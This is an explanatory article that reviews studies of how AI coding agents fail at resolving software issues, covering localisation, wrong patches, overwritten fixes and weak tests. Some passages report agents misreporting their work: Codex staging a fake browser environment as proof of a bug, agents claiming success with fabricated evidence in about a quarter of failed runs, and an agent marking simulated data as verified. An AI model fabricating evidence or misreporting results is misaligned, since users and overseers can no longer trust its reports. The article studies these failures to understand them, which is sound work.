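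Jiang and colleagues added warnings to the prompts for tasks that models had consistently failed. One issue mentioned a single type of error, but the hidden tests required the patch to handle a second type too. When the prompt warned that issue descriptions may be incomplete and that tests often cover more than the descriptions mention, all three models handled both types. This shows that the models could write the right code. But the researchers knew what the hidden tests required when they wrote the warning, so the result doesn't show that a general warning would work as well elsewhere.

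Prompts did not make up for missing domain knowledge. An agent that doesn't know the HTTP rule about page lengths can't list it as a requirement, however carefully it rereads the issue. For these cases, the researchers recommend giving agents a way to look up official documentation.

People can also put more detail into the issue, although length alone is a poor predictor of success. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that three older tools did best on the shortest issues, probably because those bugs tended to be simple. Success fell as descriptions grew towards 500 tokens, then rose again for the longest ones, which often included error logs, code samples and exact steps.

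### Project instruction files

Standing instruction files such as AGENTS.md have had little measurable effect on whether agents solve their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that already had such files. The developers' own files raised the resolve rate by 2.4% on average. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the resolve rate, again by an amount that chance could explain, and raised the cost of a run by more than 20%.

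The agents did use the files. They ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which helps explain the extra cost. But the project overviews in many files did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear benefit from instruction files, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 55.6% with the instruction file in its prompt and 53.3% without it, while Codex solved 56.9% with it and 58.8% without. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since it would have missed even a 30-point gain 43% of the time.

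Its analysis of patches that nearly passed is more informative. In one task, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code retried after the login failed. That was a poor design choice, and no fact about the project in the instruction file would have corrected it. An instruction file also does little to prevent misreading, because its author writes it before anyone has filed the issue.

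These files may be more useful for telling an agent how to work. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment and in only one project, so it needs confirming.

Voria and colleagues found that agents' compliance in real projects averaged 63.6% for rules about how to write the code and 49.2% for rules about testing. A team that relies on a particular test therefore has good reason to make the harness run it.

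Instruction files also go out of date, as in Xu and Wu's experiment. They added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever the code conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting working code, and every run passed its tests.

The file was the outdated source in all of their projects, which supports this rule. But in a project halfway through a move to a new convention, the rule could make an agent copy the old code that the team is trying to replace. Reporting the disagreement is useful in both situations because someone can then correct whichever source is wrong.

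## How do agents choose the wrong file, and how often is that the cause of failure?

After reading the issue, an agent has to find the code that needs to change. A SWE-bench project has more than 11,000 functions on average, too many to read, so the agent has to search. Strong agents usually find the main file, and on Python benchmarks a wrong file accounts for roughly one failure in ten. Agents have more trouble finding the right function inside the file and handling changes that involve several files.

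### How agents search a project

The simplest way to choose a file is to list the project's folders and guess from the file names. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives an example from Django where this didn't help. The task was to let `FilePathField`, which stores a file path, accept a function that works out the folder while the program runs. Agentless, a repair tool that ranks files partly by showing a language model the folder listing, chose files such as `serializer.py` and wrote its patch there. The right file was `__init__.py`. Large Python projects contain many files with that name, so the name doesn't show what a file contains.

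Agents also search the text of every file for a word from the issue. In a 2025 study of failures in issue solving, Liu and colleagues examined 150 SWE-bench Verified issues that at least one of three tools had failed to solve. One issue concerned the short form of the "verbose" option in Pylint, a linter for Python. One tool searched for "verbose" several times and found matches in the documentation, the configuration files and the checking code. It then edited a file that describes the options, but the bug was in three other files, which process command-line input.

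Keyword search works badly when the issue uses common words. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* cites a bug described as "RuntimeWarning on Overflow", words that appear far more often in the project's templates and documentation than in its source code.

An issue that names a specific class or proposes a specific change can also lead an agent to the wrong part of the code. Another issue in the 2025 study reported that Django's MultiValueField, a form field made of several smaller ones, let users leave required parts blank. The agent rewrote the checks in that class and never opened boundfield.py, where the fix belonged. In a third case, the reporter of a scikit-learn bug proposed a detailed change to the code that formats the output. The tool followed the proposal, although the data had already lost its original types when the program read it in.

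If the program crashes, the agent can use the stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress when it crashed. The last entry shows the line that crashed, but the fault may be in an earlier one. In SymPy, a library for algebra, a function in radsimp.py crashed because it tried to take the first item of an empty list. The agent changed that function to handle empty lists. The developers instead fixed sqrtdenest.py, which should have checked the list before passing it on.

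Many agents make this kind of mistake on the same tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identifies 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 19 agents solved, even though each reference patch changed at most ten lines in one file. It attributes ten of these failures to poor judgement about the program's design. In some, the agents changed the code that called a faulty function instead of the function itself, or the code that used a wrong value instead of the code that produced it. A few of these tasks may have unfair tests, as OpenAI found for other tasks when it audited the benchmark.

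An agent that starts again may still go to the same wrong file. In an example from *SWE-Replay* (2026), the agent kept returning to message.py on new attempts, although the fault was in utils.py. It found the right file only when the software steered new attempts towards parts of the project it had previously ignored.

Some tools search by meaning instead of exact words. They split the code into pieces and use a model to convert each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. They convert the issue the same way and return the pieces closest to it. Al Mamun and Uddin tested this method on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. It ranked the right file first for 35.0% of issues when the tool split the code at arbitrary points, and for 41.7% when it kept functions whole and added each file's path. Their full system, BLAgent, also rewrites the issue into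 two search queries and has a language model inspect the candidates. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranked the right file first for 86.7% of issues.

For 14 issues, BLAgent's list of candidate files did not include the right one, so the model could not choose it. In seven of these, the issue and the faulty code used different vocabulary. One issue described a problem with `ceiling`, a function that rounds numbers up, and the search returned a file full of rounding functions, but the fix was in the code for multiplication. In five more, the search found the code where the symptom appeared, but the fault was in another file that this code relied on. The last two were feature requests, so there was no faulty code to find.

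Ten of the 14 issues came from SymPy. Its users describe mathematical results, while its code works with abstract algebraic operations. Django's developers tend to use the same words for things as its users do, which makes the right file easier to find. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), a test of file search on 427 samples from real programming work, likewise includes cases where the faulty file doesn't resemble the problem description. No search method it tested was best for every kind of work.

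### Precision and recall

Researchers usually describe a search with two numbers. Precision is the share of the opened files that the agent needed, and recall is the share of the needed files that it opened:

- precision = needed files opened ÷ all files opened
- recall = needed files opened ÷ all files needed

Suppose the correct fix for the sports club changes three files: the date parser, the import code and the sign-up form. The agent opens ten files, including the parser and the import code but not the form. Its precision is 2/10, or 20%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%.

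Low precision mostly wastes time and money. Low recall is more serious, because the agent can't correctly change a file it doesn't know about. The two numbers should be read together, because an agent could get perfect recall by opening every file in the project.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, calculated precision and recall for the files the agent opened, the functions it saw and the functions it changed. If the sports club agent changes four functions, including two of the three that the developers changed, its precision for edits is 50% and its recall is 67%.

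The researchers counted code as needed if the reference patch changed it. This standard is reasonable for many bugs. In 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. But these were probably the easier tasks, and the standard would count a correct fix in a different place as a miss.

### How often agents miss the right code

Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses. They assigned each failed run to the first stage at which recall fell below 50%. If recall never fell that low, they concluded the agent had edited the right functions but written a wrong patch. The table shows results for SWE-Agent, a harness with dedicated tools for viewing and editing files. PolyBench Verified is a benchmark of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

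| What went wrong | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | All seven models, SWE-bench Verified | All seven models, PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 47.0% |
| Opened the files but missed the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Saw the functions but edited elsewhere | 20.9% | 8.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but wrote a wrong patch | 68.1% | 31.2% | 56.9% | 19.3% |

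On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 failed about ten times as often by writing a wrong patch in the right functions as by not finding the files. The last row is somewhat generous, though, because it can include runs that missed some of the needed files and edits. The sports club agent has a recall of 67% for both, so its run would be counted there even though the sign-up form still doesn't work. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 30% and 70%. For the five stronger models, wrong patches in the right functions remained the largest group each time, at 53% to 72% of failures.

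The averages for all seven models exaggerate how much trouble a good agent has with files. The two weakest models solved only about one in seven SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, failed at file search in 99.2% of its unsolved PolyBench tasks. Without those two, the share of failures that involve file search still rises from about 11% on SWE-bench Verified to 29% on PolyBench, and GPT-5's share nearly tripled. The benchmarks also use different projects, so the additional languages may not be the only reason for the increase.

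Agents also struggle to find the right code to edit in specialised languages. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on AL, a language for business software. Of 176 failures, 44.3% were wrong fixes in the right part of the code and 5.7% were patches that did not build. That leaves up to half in which the agent edited the wrong file or the wrong part of the right file.

The harness matters too. Qwen3-Coder-480B opened the right files but missed the right functions in 10.7% of its failures with SWE-Agent's tools, and in 40.3% of its failures in a harness that offered only shell commands. *RepoNav* (2026) suggests that such problems arise partly because shell commands return raw text, from which the agent has to work out how the project fits together. Similarity search has a related weakness because it returns a flat list of fragments.

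### Why estimates range from 7% to 82%

Jiang and colleagues attributed 7% of failures to errors in localisation (finding the code to change), while Al Mamun and Uddin attributed about 82% of theirs to such errors. Much of the difference comes from how the studies define a wrong location. Al Mamun and Uddin examined 177 issues that Agentless failed to solve when BLAgent chose the files and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did the rest. The next table compares their figures with those of Kim and colleagues for GPT-5.

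| What counts as a wrong location | GPT-5 in SWE-Agent | GPT-OSS-120B in Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Wrong file or function | 31.9% | 55.3% |
| Wrong file, function or line | Not measured | 81.9% |

When only wrong files are counted, the share is between about 7% and 11% in all three studies. In most of the runs that make up the 82%, the tool had the right file but then chose the wrong function or line.

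Agentless is also less able than an agent to recover from a bad choice. It always chooses three files, then functions inside them, then lines, and only then writes patches. An agent that sees a failing test can go back and open another file. Some of Agentless's errors had little to do with understanding code. In one, the model named the right function but formatted its answer in a way the tool couldn't read, so the tool continued without it.

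The studies also assign causes differently. Al Mamun and Uddin blamed each failure on the first stage where the tool's choice differed from the developers' patch. They accepted a line within about five lines of the right one, and sometimes a similar line slightly further away. Blaming the first difference doesn't show that 82% of the issues would have been solved with the right location, since the model might still have written a wrong patch. When they gave Agentless the correct line for one of these issues, a Django bug, it wrote a correct patch.

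Jiang and colleagues counted only the earliest error, so if an agent misread an issue and therefore opened the wrong file, they could count the failure as a misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues looked only at where the agent went, so they could count the same run as a file-search failure.

In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, 51.3% of the issues that Agentless failed to resolve contained a localisation error. But one failure could have several labels, and many of those issues also had other errors. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) is more informative because it gives each failure one main label for the earliest mistake and extra labels for later problems with repair or checking.

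### Missing a second file

An agent can find the main file and still miss another that has to change. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) checked whether patches from three agents changed every file in the reference patch. In failed runs, 19% to 28% of patches missed at least one file. That is much higher than GPT-5's 6.7%, partly because the agents used older models and partly because the test was stricter. An agent that opens only one of two necessary files meets the 50% cut-off used by Kim and colleagues but fails this test.

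SWE-bench Verified gives agents few chances to miss some of the files that need changing. Judging by figures in the study by Liu and colleagues, the developers changed more than one file for only about 70 of the 500 issues. The three tools solved 55% to 58% of the single-file issues, but only 11% to 25% of the multi-file issues. Multi-file issues are probably harder in other ways too, so missed files don't explain the whole gap. However, only six of Agentless's 497 patches changed more than one file.

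A patch that changes fewer files than the developers did isn't always wrong. Agentless solved 13 of the multi-file issues, 12 of them by changing a single file. Some of those patches may be simpler solutions, and others may have omissions that the tests didn't cover.

An agent could easily miss a file when working on Django's database constraints, which are rules that the database enforces, such as that a price can't be negative. Django has a base class with the code that all constraints share, and a subclass for each kind, which inherits that code and adds its own. The base class and two common subclasses are in one file. But a third subclass, which works only with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports, is in a separate folder with other PostgreSQL features.

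Suppose an issue asks for a new option on every constraint. An agent might add it to the base class and to the two subclasses in the same file. The change looks complete, but the PostgreSQL subclass, which is in another file, has its own list of accepted options and would reject the new one. If the agent runs its tests on another database, they won't run the code it missed.

A related error is to write correct code but fail to connect it to the rest of the program, which *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) calls an integration error. In some cases, the program never ran the new code. In others, the agent had put it in a similar function instead of the one the request named. Across ten models working through chains of requests, these errors ranged from 4% of failures for Claude Opus 5.5 to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8.

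### Reading too little of the right file

An agent can open the right file and still miss the relevant code. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests search separately from repair, using 848 issues from 203 projects in ten programming languages. An agent receives an issue and returns a ranked list of relevant code, up to a fixed number of lines. The researchers compare this list with the code that other agents read when they solved the same issue.

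According to The Decoder, general coding agents found the right files reliably but covered only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. Claude Code, Codex and three other agents scored nearly the same, and changing the underlying model did not remove the gap. CoSIL, a research system, covered many more lines by following the connections between pieces of code.

The 14% to 19% figure probably makes agents look worse than they are, because the relevant lines are those that successful runs had read, and some may not have been necessary. The length limit also restricts how much an agent can include, whereas in an ordinary run it can return to a file whenever it needs to.

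The researchers also tested how much of this code a model needs to write a repair, by showing it 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the relevant code. On the easier tasks, most repairs failed when the model saw less than half, and the success rate rose sharply between 50% and 75%. Adding irrelevant code did little harm once the model had the important parts. On the harder tasks, even showing all the relevant code helped much less.

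This suggests that agents are right to read more code than they will change. In the study by Kim and colleagues, agents opened an average of eight to ten files per task, although the reference patches changed only 1.4. *ContextBench* (2026), which compares what agents read with the code that experts marked as necessary, also found that agents favor recall over precision.

### How much better file choice helps

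Better file choice helps most when a tool can't correct its own early mistakes. Al Mamun and Uddin replaced Agentless's method of choosing files with BLAgent. In the best of three runs with each method, the number of issues solved rose from 83 to 102 out of 300. The difference across all three runs was larger than chance would easily explain. The original method had missed the right file in 35% to 50% of the issues that only the BLAgent version solved, depending on the run.

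The gain is smaller for an agent that can already search freely. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 that a file was relevant whenever it opened one that the reference patch changes. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4.6 percentage points. GPT-5 had failed 34% of the tasks without these messages, so they removed only about one failure in seven. The messages couldn't help with files the agent never opened.

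No reference patch exists outside a benchmark, so the researchers also tried sending the message whenever at least three of six other models had opened the same file. GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, a difference that chance could explain. It solved 39 new tasks but failed 24 that it had solved before. About half of the confirmations were for files that the reference patch did not change, which probably misled the agent in some runs.

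### Finding every affected file

Before changing shared code, an agent can search for everything that depends on it. For a class, that means its subclasses, any subclasses of those, and the code that creates objects from it. For a function, it means every caller. In the Django example, searching the whole project for the base class's name would find the PostgreSQL subclass. In the sports club's program, searching for calls to the date parser would find the sign-up form.

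Plain text search finds most of these connections, but it can miss code that refers to a function by another name. Many code editors use a language server, a program that analyses code and can list the references to a function or class. *BC-Bench* recommends testing agents with such tools. They can also miss connections, because some programs determine which function to call only while running.

The agent can then write down the affected files before it edits anything. For the sports club, the list might be:

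- **Date parser:** add an option for birth dates.
- **Import code:** switch the option on.
- **Sign-up form:** switch the option on.
- **Membership renewal:** no change, because it reads expiry dates.

The last entry is useful because it records that the agent considered the file and why it didn't change it. A harness can compare the list with the finished patch and prompt the agent about any file it planned to change but didn't. It can also require the list. *ContextBench* does something similar for measurement. One of its agents can't submit a patch until it has listed every source file and line range it examined.

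*RepoMirage* (2026) gives this job to a separate agent, which explores the relevant folders and describes what each file does. The agent must base its conclusions on running small pieces of the program, and its instructions warn against trusting file names. A second agent then reads the description and makes the change.

A list can't include a file that the agent never found, so the searches are worth recording too. A reviewer can then see whether the agent looked for every caller or stopped at the first file that seemed right.

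## Why do agents that reach the right code still write the wrong fix?

An agent that has found the right function still has to work out what is wrong there and what the fix must cover. Kim and colleagues found that strong models fail mostly at this stage. Some agents settle on the wrong cause and never reconsider it. Others fix only part of the problem or overwrite a fix that was already correct.

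### Settling on the first explanation

Once an agent has found a plausible cause, it can treat each later failure as a minor gap in a mostly correct fix. In the sports club example, lowering the threshold corrects the reported date, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. The agent may then add a special case for 2045 without checking whether the threshold was the problem.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, calls this anchoring, or premature commitment. The label applies when a model had the chance to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives before naming a definite cause. For example, a model might name high memory use as the cause without suggesting the network or the disk, despite alerts that point to them.

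The wording of a bug report can determine an agent's first explanation of the bug. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. One bug was in the main server code of ZooKeeper, a program that helps such machines coordinate. But the report emphasized problems with the quorum, the majority of machines that must agree on a change, and agents often narrowed their search to the quorum folder early. Agents in this benchmark rarely reopened the search when their first explanation was wrong. One reason is that an agent can test whether a patch works but often has no easy way to test whether a suspected cause is the real one.

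An agent may keep a belief despite clear evidence against it. In 19 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent acknowledged evidence against its belief and carried on regardless. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs, agents responded to signs of trouble, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the agent's next action but not the belief behind it.

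The engineer Dan Luu describes an extreme case in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In 2025, Luu asked Codex which commit (a saved change in a project's history) within a range of dates had introduced a bug. Codex named a commit from after that range, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. As proof, it produced a video of the feature working before that commit and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. This is one person's account of an older model, but it shows why evidence that an agent produces for its own theory needs an independent check.

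Missing information, as well as poor reasoning, can lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code through real incidents in a company's message-sending system. Five incidents depended on how simultaneous operations interacted in the running system, and in all five the agent lacked access to some of the information it needed. It revised its theories, but each wrong guess required another release of the software.

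### Errors that stay hidden

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces when runs go wrong and when the damage becomes visible. The researchers collected 3,843 runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. They kept 1,794 runs on 89 tasks for comparison, and 1,184 of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

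In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered (lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Agents usually had less time to recover than the table suggests. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap.

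In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a command to save the work reported that there was no project there.

Zhao and colleagues also classified what caused each decisive error.

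| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread output, ignored a warning sign or acted too soon | 12.2% |
| Lacked the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Chose a reasonable plan but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Outside obstacle or other cause | 9.4% |

The first three rows make up about 58% of failures. In these runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could have checked it, but used it badly. For example, one agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as an administrator isn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared folder and set one up in the wrong location instead.

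After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs ended quickly. In another 24%, the agent noticed something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps. These runs account for 39% of the steps agents wasted after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, as in Luu's story, and this usually began at or after lock-in.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically in five steps. Signs of trouble appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because responses are counted only up to lock-in in failed runs, but until the end in successful ones.

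These errors are hard to catch in time, even for an observer. The researchers had another model read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each had already passed lock-in. It recognised only 18.2% of the runs that had, or 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It rarely flagged runs before lock-in.

The tasks differ from ordinary bug fixing, and most of the models date from 2025. The exact step numbers are less certain than they look, because people chose them knowing how each run ended.

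Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such hindsight in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting agents from points in the middle of failed runs. They measured the damage done at step t as V(t − 1) − V(t), where V(t) is the share of restarts from step t that succeed. Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of fresh runs, 55% of restarts from step 9 and only 10% of restarts from step 10. Step 10 then removed 45 of the original 60 percentage points.

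The researchers made these measurements for 47 failed SWE-bench Verified runs by one open model, using about 331 restarts per run. Four language models then read the same runs and picked the step they judged to be the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they picked, the chance of success had not fallen. Only seven of their 188 answers identified the step that did the most damage. A human annotator also chose a harmless step in five of the ten cases the researchers could test.

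These judges looked for the first mistake, whereas Zhao's annotators looked for the decisive one, so the experiment doesn't overturn the finding that runs go wrong early. It does suggest treating "step 7" as a rough estimate. Some runs may have no decisive step, since about two thirds of the steps the judges picked came from runs in which no single step caused half the damage.

### Repairs that are too narrow, too broad or in the wrong place

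Partial fixes were the most common kind of strategy and logic error in the study by Jiang and colleagues. In one example, Astropy, a library for astronomers, crashed when a user tried to save a table as text with extra header rows, such as a row of units. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired the code that writes the table, and saving worked.

Astropy can also load these tables, but its loading code started reading data at a fixed line. When the file had extra header rows, the code tried to read the headers as numbers and crashed. The reference patch also changes the loading code to find where the data begins. The issue was only about writing tables, but a test that saved a table and loaded it again would have revealed the crash.

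A fix can also be much larger than necessary. Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, lets add-ons modify a file's text before it processes the file. This didn't work for files included inside other files. GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from Docutils, a library that Sphinx depends on, and inserted the missing step into the copy. The reference patch intercepts the one function call that passes the included text along, without copying the library's code.

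Jiang and colleagues object that the copy would miss every future security fix and improvement to Docutils. They don't identify the hidden test that the patch failed, so the case is better evidence of poor design than of why the run failed. It is still a useful warning, because a copy like this could work perfectly when someone approves it.

In another Astropy case, Claude's fix converted too many kinds of data. The library was wrongly converting low-precision decimal numbers to a higher precision. Claude changed the rule to convert everything except decimal and complex numbers. This fixed the reported bug, but it also turned true-or-false values into numbers and broke an existing test. The reference patch converts only whole numbers.

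Sometimes the agent understands the fault but repairs it in the wrong part of the program. *Beyond Resolution Rates* gives an example from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution and records the original value. When a user saved the chart, the file contained the doubled value, so each round of saving and loading doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent worked this out, but then changed four files to try to stop the on-screen doubling, which was intentional. The three-line reference patch restores the original value just before saving, a solution that none of the 19 agents found.

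### A correct idea and a failed edit

An agent can also give up a correct explanation because of false evidence against it. The scikit-learn library has a tool that sorts numbers into groups by finding the centre of each group and placing the boundaries halfway between neighbouring centres. The centres sometimes came out in the wrong order. If they were 5, 1 and 3, the boundaries would be 3 and 2, and the tool would fail because boundaries have to increase.

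GPT-5 correctly decided to sort the centres first. It tried to make the change with `sed`, a command that finds and replaces text, but the search text didn't match the file. `sed` doesn't treat a missing match as an error, so it reported success without changing anything. When the test failed again, the agent reasoned that the error persisted "even after sorting centers" and decided to sort the boundaries instead.

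That removes the error message but can put the boundaries in the wrong places. In the example, sorting the boundaries gives 2 and 3. Sorting the centres instead gives 1, 3 and 5, which produce the correct boundaries, 2 and 4.

Tool problems like this one were rare in the study, but they are worth preventing because the check is simple. After each edit, the harness can compare the file with its earlier version and notify the agent if nothing changed. Advice to reconsider the diagnosis after a failed test would have hurt here, since the diagnosis was right.

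### Overwriting a good fix

Kim and colleagues examined more closely 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. One of these runs involved a real bug much like the sports club's. When Django read dates sent between browsers and web servers, it placed every two-digit year below 70 in the 2000s. The reference patch instead places a year in the previous century if it would otherwise fall more than 50 years after the current year. In 2026, for example, 76 means 2076 and 77 means 1977.

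GPT-5 found the right file but replaced the year calculation with code for the month and day. It then rewrote the year code without the 50-year rule. Two more edits failed because its earlier changes had removed the text it was trying to replace. The patch it submitted changed only an unrelated file.

To classify the runs, the researchers compared the edits each agent made along the way with the reference patch. They measured how much of the code that the patch removes, and how many of the words and symbols that it adds, also appeared in the agent's edits. They also counted the agent's edits to the right files. They then used fixed rules to give each run one label.

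| Pattern | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits that did not lead to a fix | 266 | 29.1% |
| An edit close to the reference patch, later spoiled | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missing special case | 72 | 7.9% |
| Read the right file but made no recorded edit to it | 16 | 1.8% |

The first two rows add up to 39.7%. The researchers call this group coherence collapse, meaning the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or damaged its progress.

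The evidence is strongest for the 97 runs with a spoiled edit. To be counted, the agent's edits had to overlap with more than half of both the removed and the added code. On closer comparison, five runs contained an edit identical to the reference patch except for spacing, 25 came close, 66 matched in part and one was different. The researchers submitted the five identical edits separately and all five passed every hidden test, so those agents had certainly solved the problem and then lost the solution.

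In one of the five, Django was adding a length check to text fields that had no maximum length. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct repair at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same repair again by replacing a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Across the 97 runs, the damaging edit typically came six steps after the correct one.

The evidence is weaker for the 266 runs with repeated edits. Runs received this label if they had at least three edits to the right files and little resemblance to the reference patch. An agent that tried three bad ideas in a row could receive it without having made any progress to lose. The label "wrong function in the right file" is also doubtful. It was the default for runs that fitted no other pattern, and the researchers had selected all 914 runs because the agent edited the right functions.

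To check the labels, a second researcher classified 100 of the runs without seeing the results of the rules. The researcher's labels matched the rules' on 90 runs when sorted into three broad groups. In the other ten, the researcher saw coherence collapse where the rules did not, so the rules may undercount it. Coherence collapse's share ranged from 36% to 56% when the researchers varied the cut-offs. The share also depended on the model. For GPT-5 it was 33.3%, slightly below the 34.2% for wrong logic.

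Comparing a fix with one reference patch measures how similar the wording is, so a promising repair with a different design scores low and a wrong one that uses the same words can score high. Among successful runs, 8.6% changed less than 80% of the functions that the developers changed, so the reference patch isn't always the only solution. All 914 runs also came from one harness, SWE-Agent, whose editing tools may affect how often agents overwrite their own work.

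### Long runs, early edits and success

In the study by Kim and colleagues, coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter. Nearly all of the increase came from repeated edits. Longer runs leave more room for these, but agents may also run longer because they are stuck. The share of failures in which the agent spoiled a good fix stayed at about 10% to 11% regardless of length, so confusion from a long history alone is unlikely to explain that damage.

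*Beyond Resolution Rates* shows how task difficulty can distort such comparisons. It covers 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, which agents fail more often. If an agent takes 30 steps on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, its failures will be longer on average even if the extra steps do no harm.

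The researchers therefore compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. This reversed the pattern, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. This comparison removes the effect of task difficulty but introduces differences between agents, and better agents may also tend to work longer. Neither comparison shows that adding steps to a run would help or hurt it.

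How agents used their steps was more informative. The next table shows how three habits correlate with resolve rates across the 19 agents. A correlation of +1 means the agents rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means they rank in opposite orders.

| Habit | Correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
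| Spending more of the run on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

Differences between models can explain these results, but task difficulty can't, since the agents worked on the same tasks. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest in the study, read for about nine steps before editing, while the one using the much older Claude 3 Opus edited immediately. Each agent kept much the same habits on small and large repairs. A stronger model may both read more before editing and write better code, without the reading causing the improvement. One agent solved 78% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks.

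Comparing the same model in two harnesses removes some of this confusion. OpenHands gives the model 5,602 characters of instructions, including a detailed workflow, while SWE-agent gives it about 350. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53.0% of tasks in OpenHands and 33.6% in SWE-agent, but the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved 70.4% and 66.6%. Detailed guidance may therefore matter less for stronger models, although the two harnesses also have different tools. To test whether reading first prevents wrong fixes, researchers would have to change only the point at which the same model can make its first edit.

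## When does passing the tests fail to show that the fix is right?

Tests run a program on a few chosen inputs, so a patch can pass all of them and still handle an untested input incorrectly, such as a birth date typed into a sports club's sign-up form.

Even the tests that benchmarks use to grade patches can miss bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the tasks' tests caught 77.1% of them. Some of the missed bugs may have been harmless edits that didn't change what the code does, but the benchmark would have accepted a patch containing any of them.

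### How tests shape the patch

A passing test is better evidence when the agent has not used that test to write the patch. Suppose the sports club's only test enters 12/05/48 as a birth date and checks that the year comes out as 1948. If an agent works out the cause, writes a repair and then runs the test once, the result is a fair check on its reasoning. If it keeps editing until the test passes, it will stop at the first change that produces 1948, which may not be the correct fix. Lowering the threshold, adding a special case for the year 48 or moving every imported date back a century would also pass the test.

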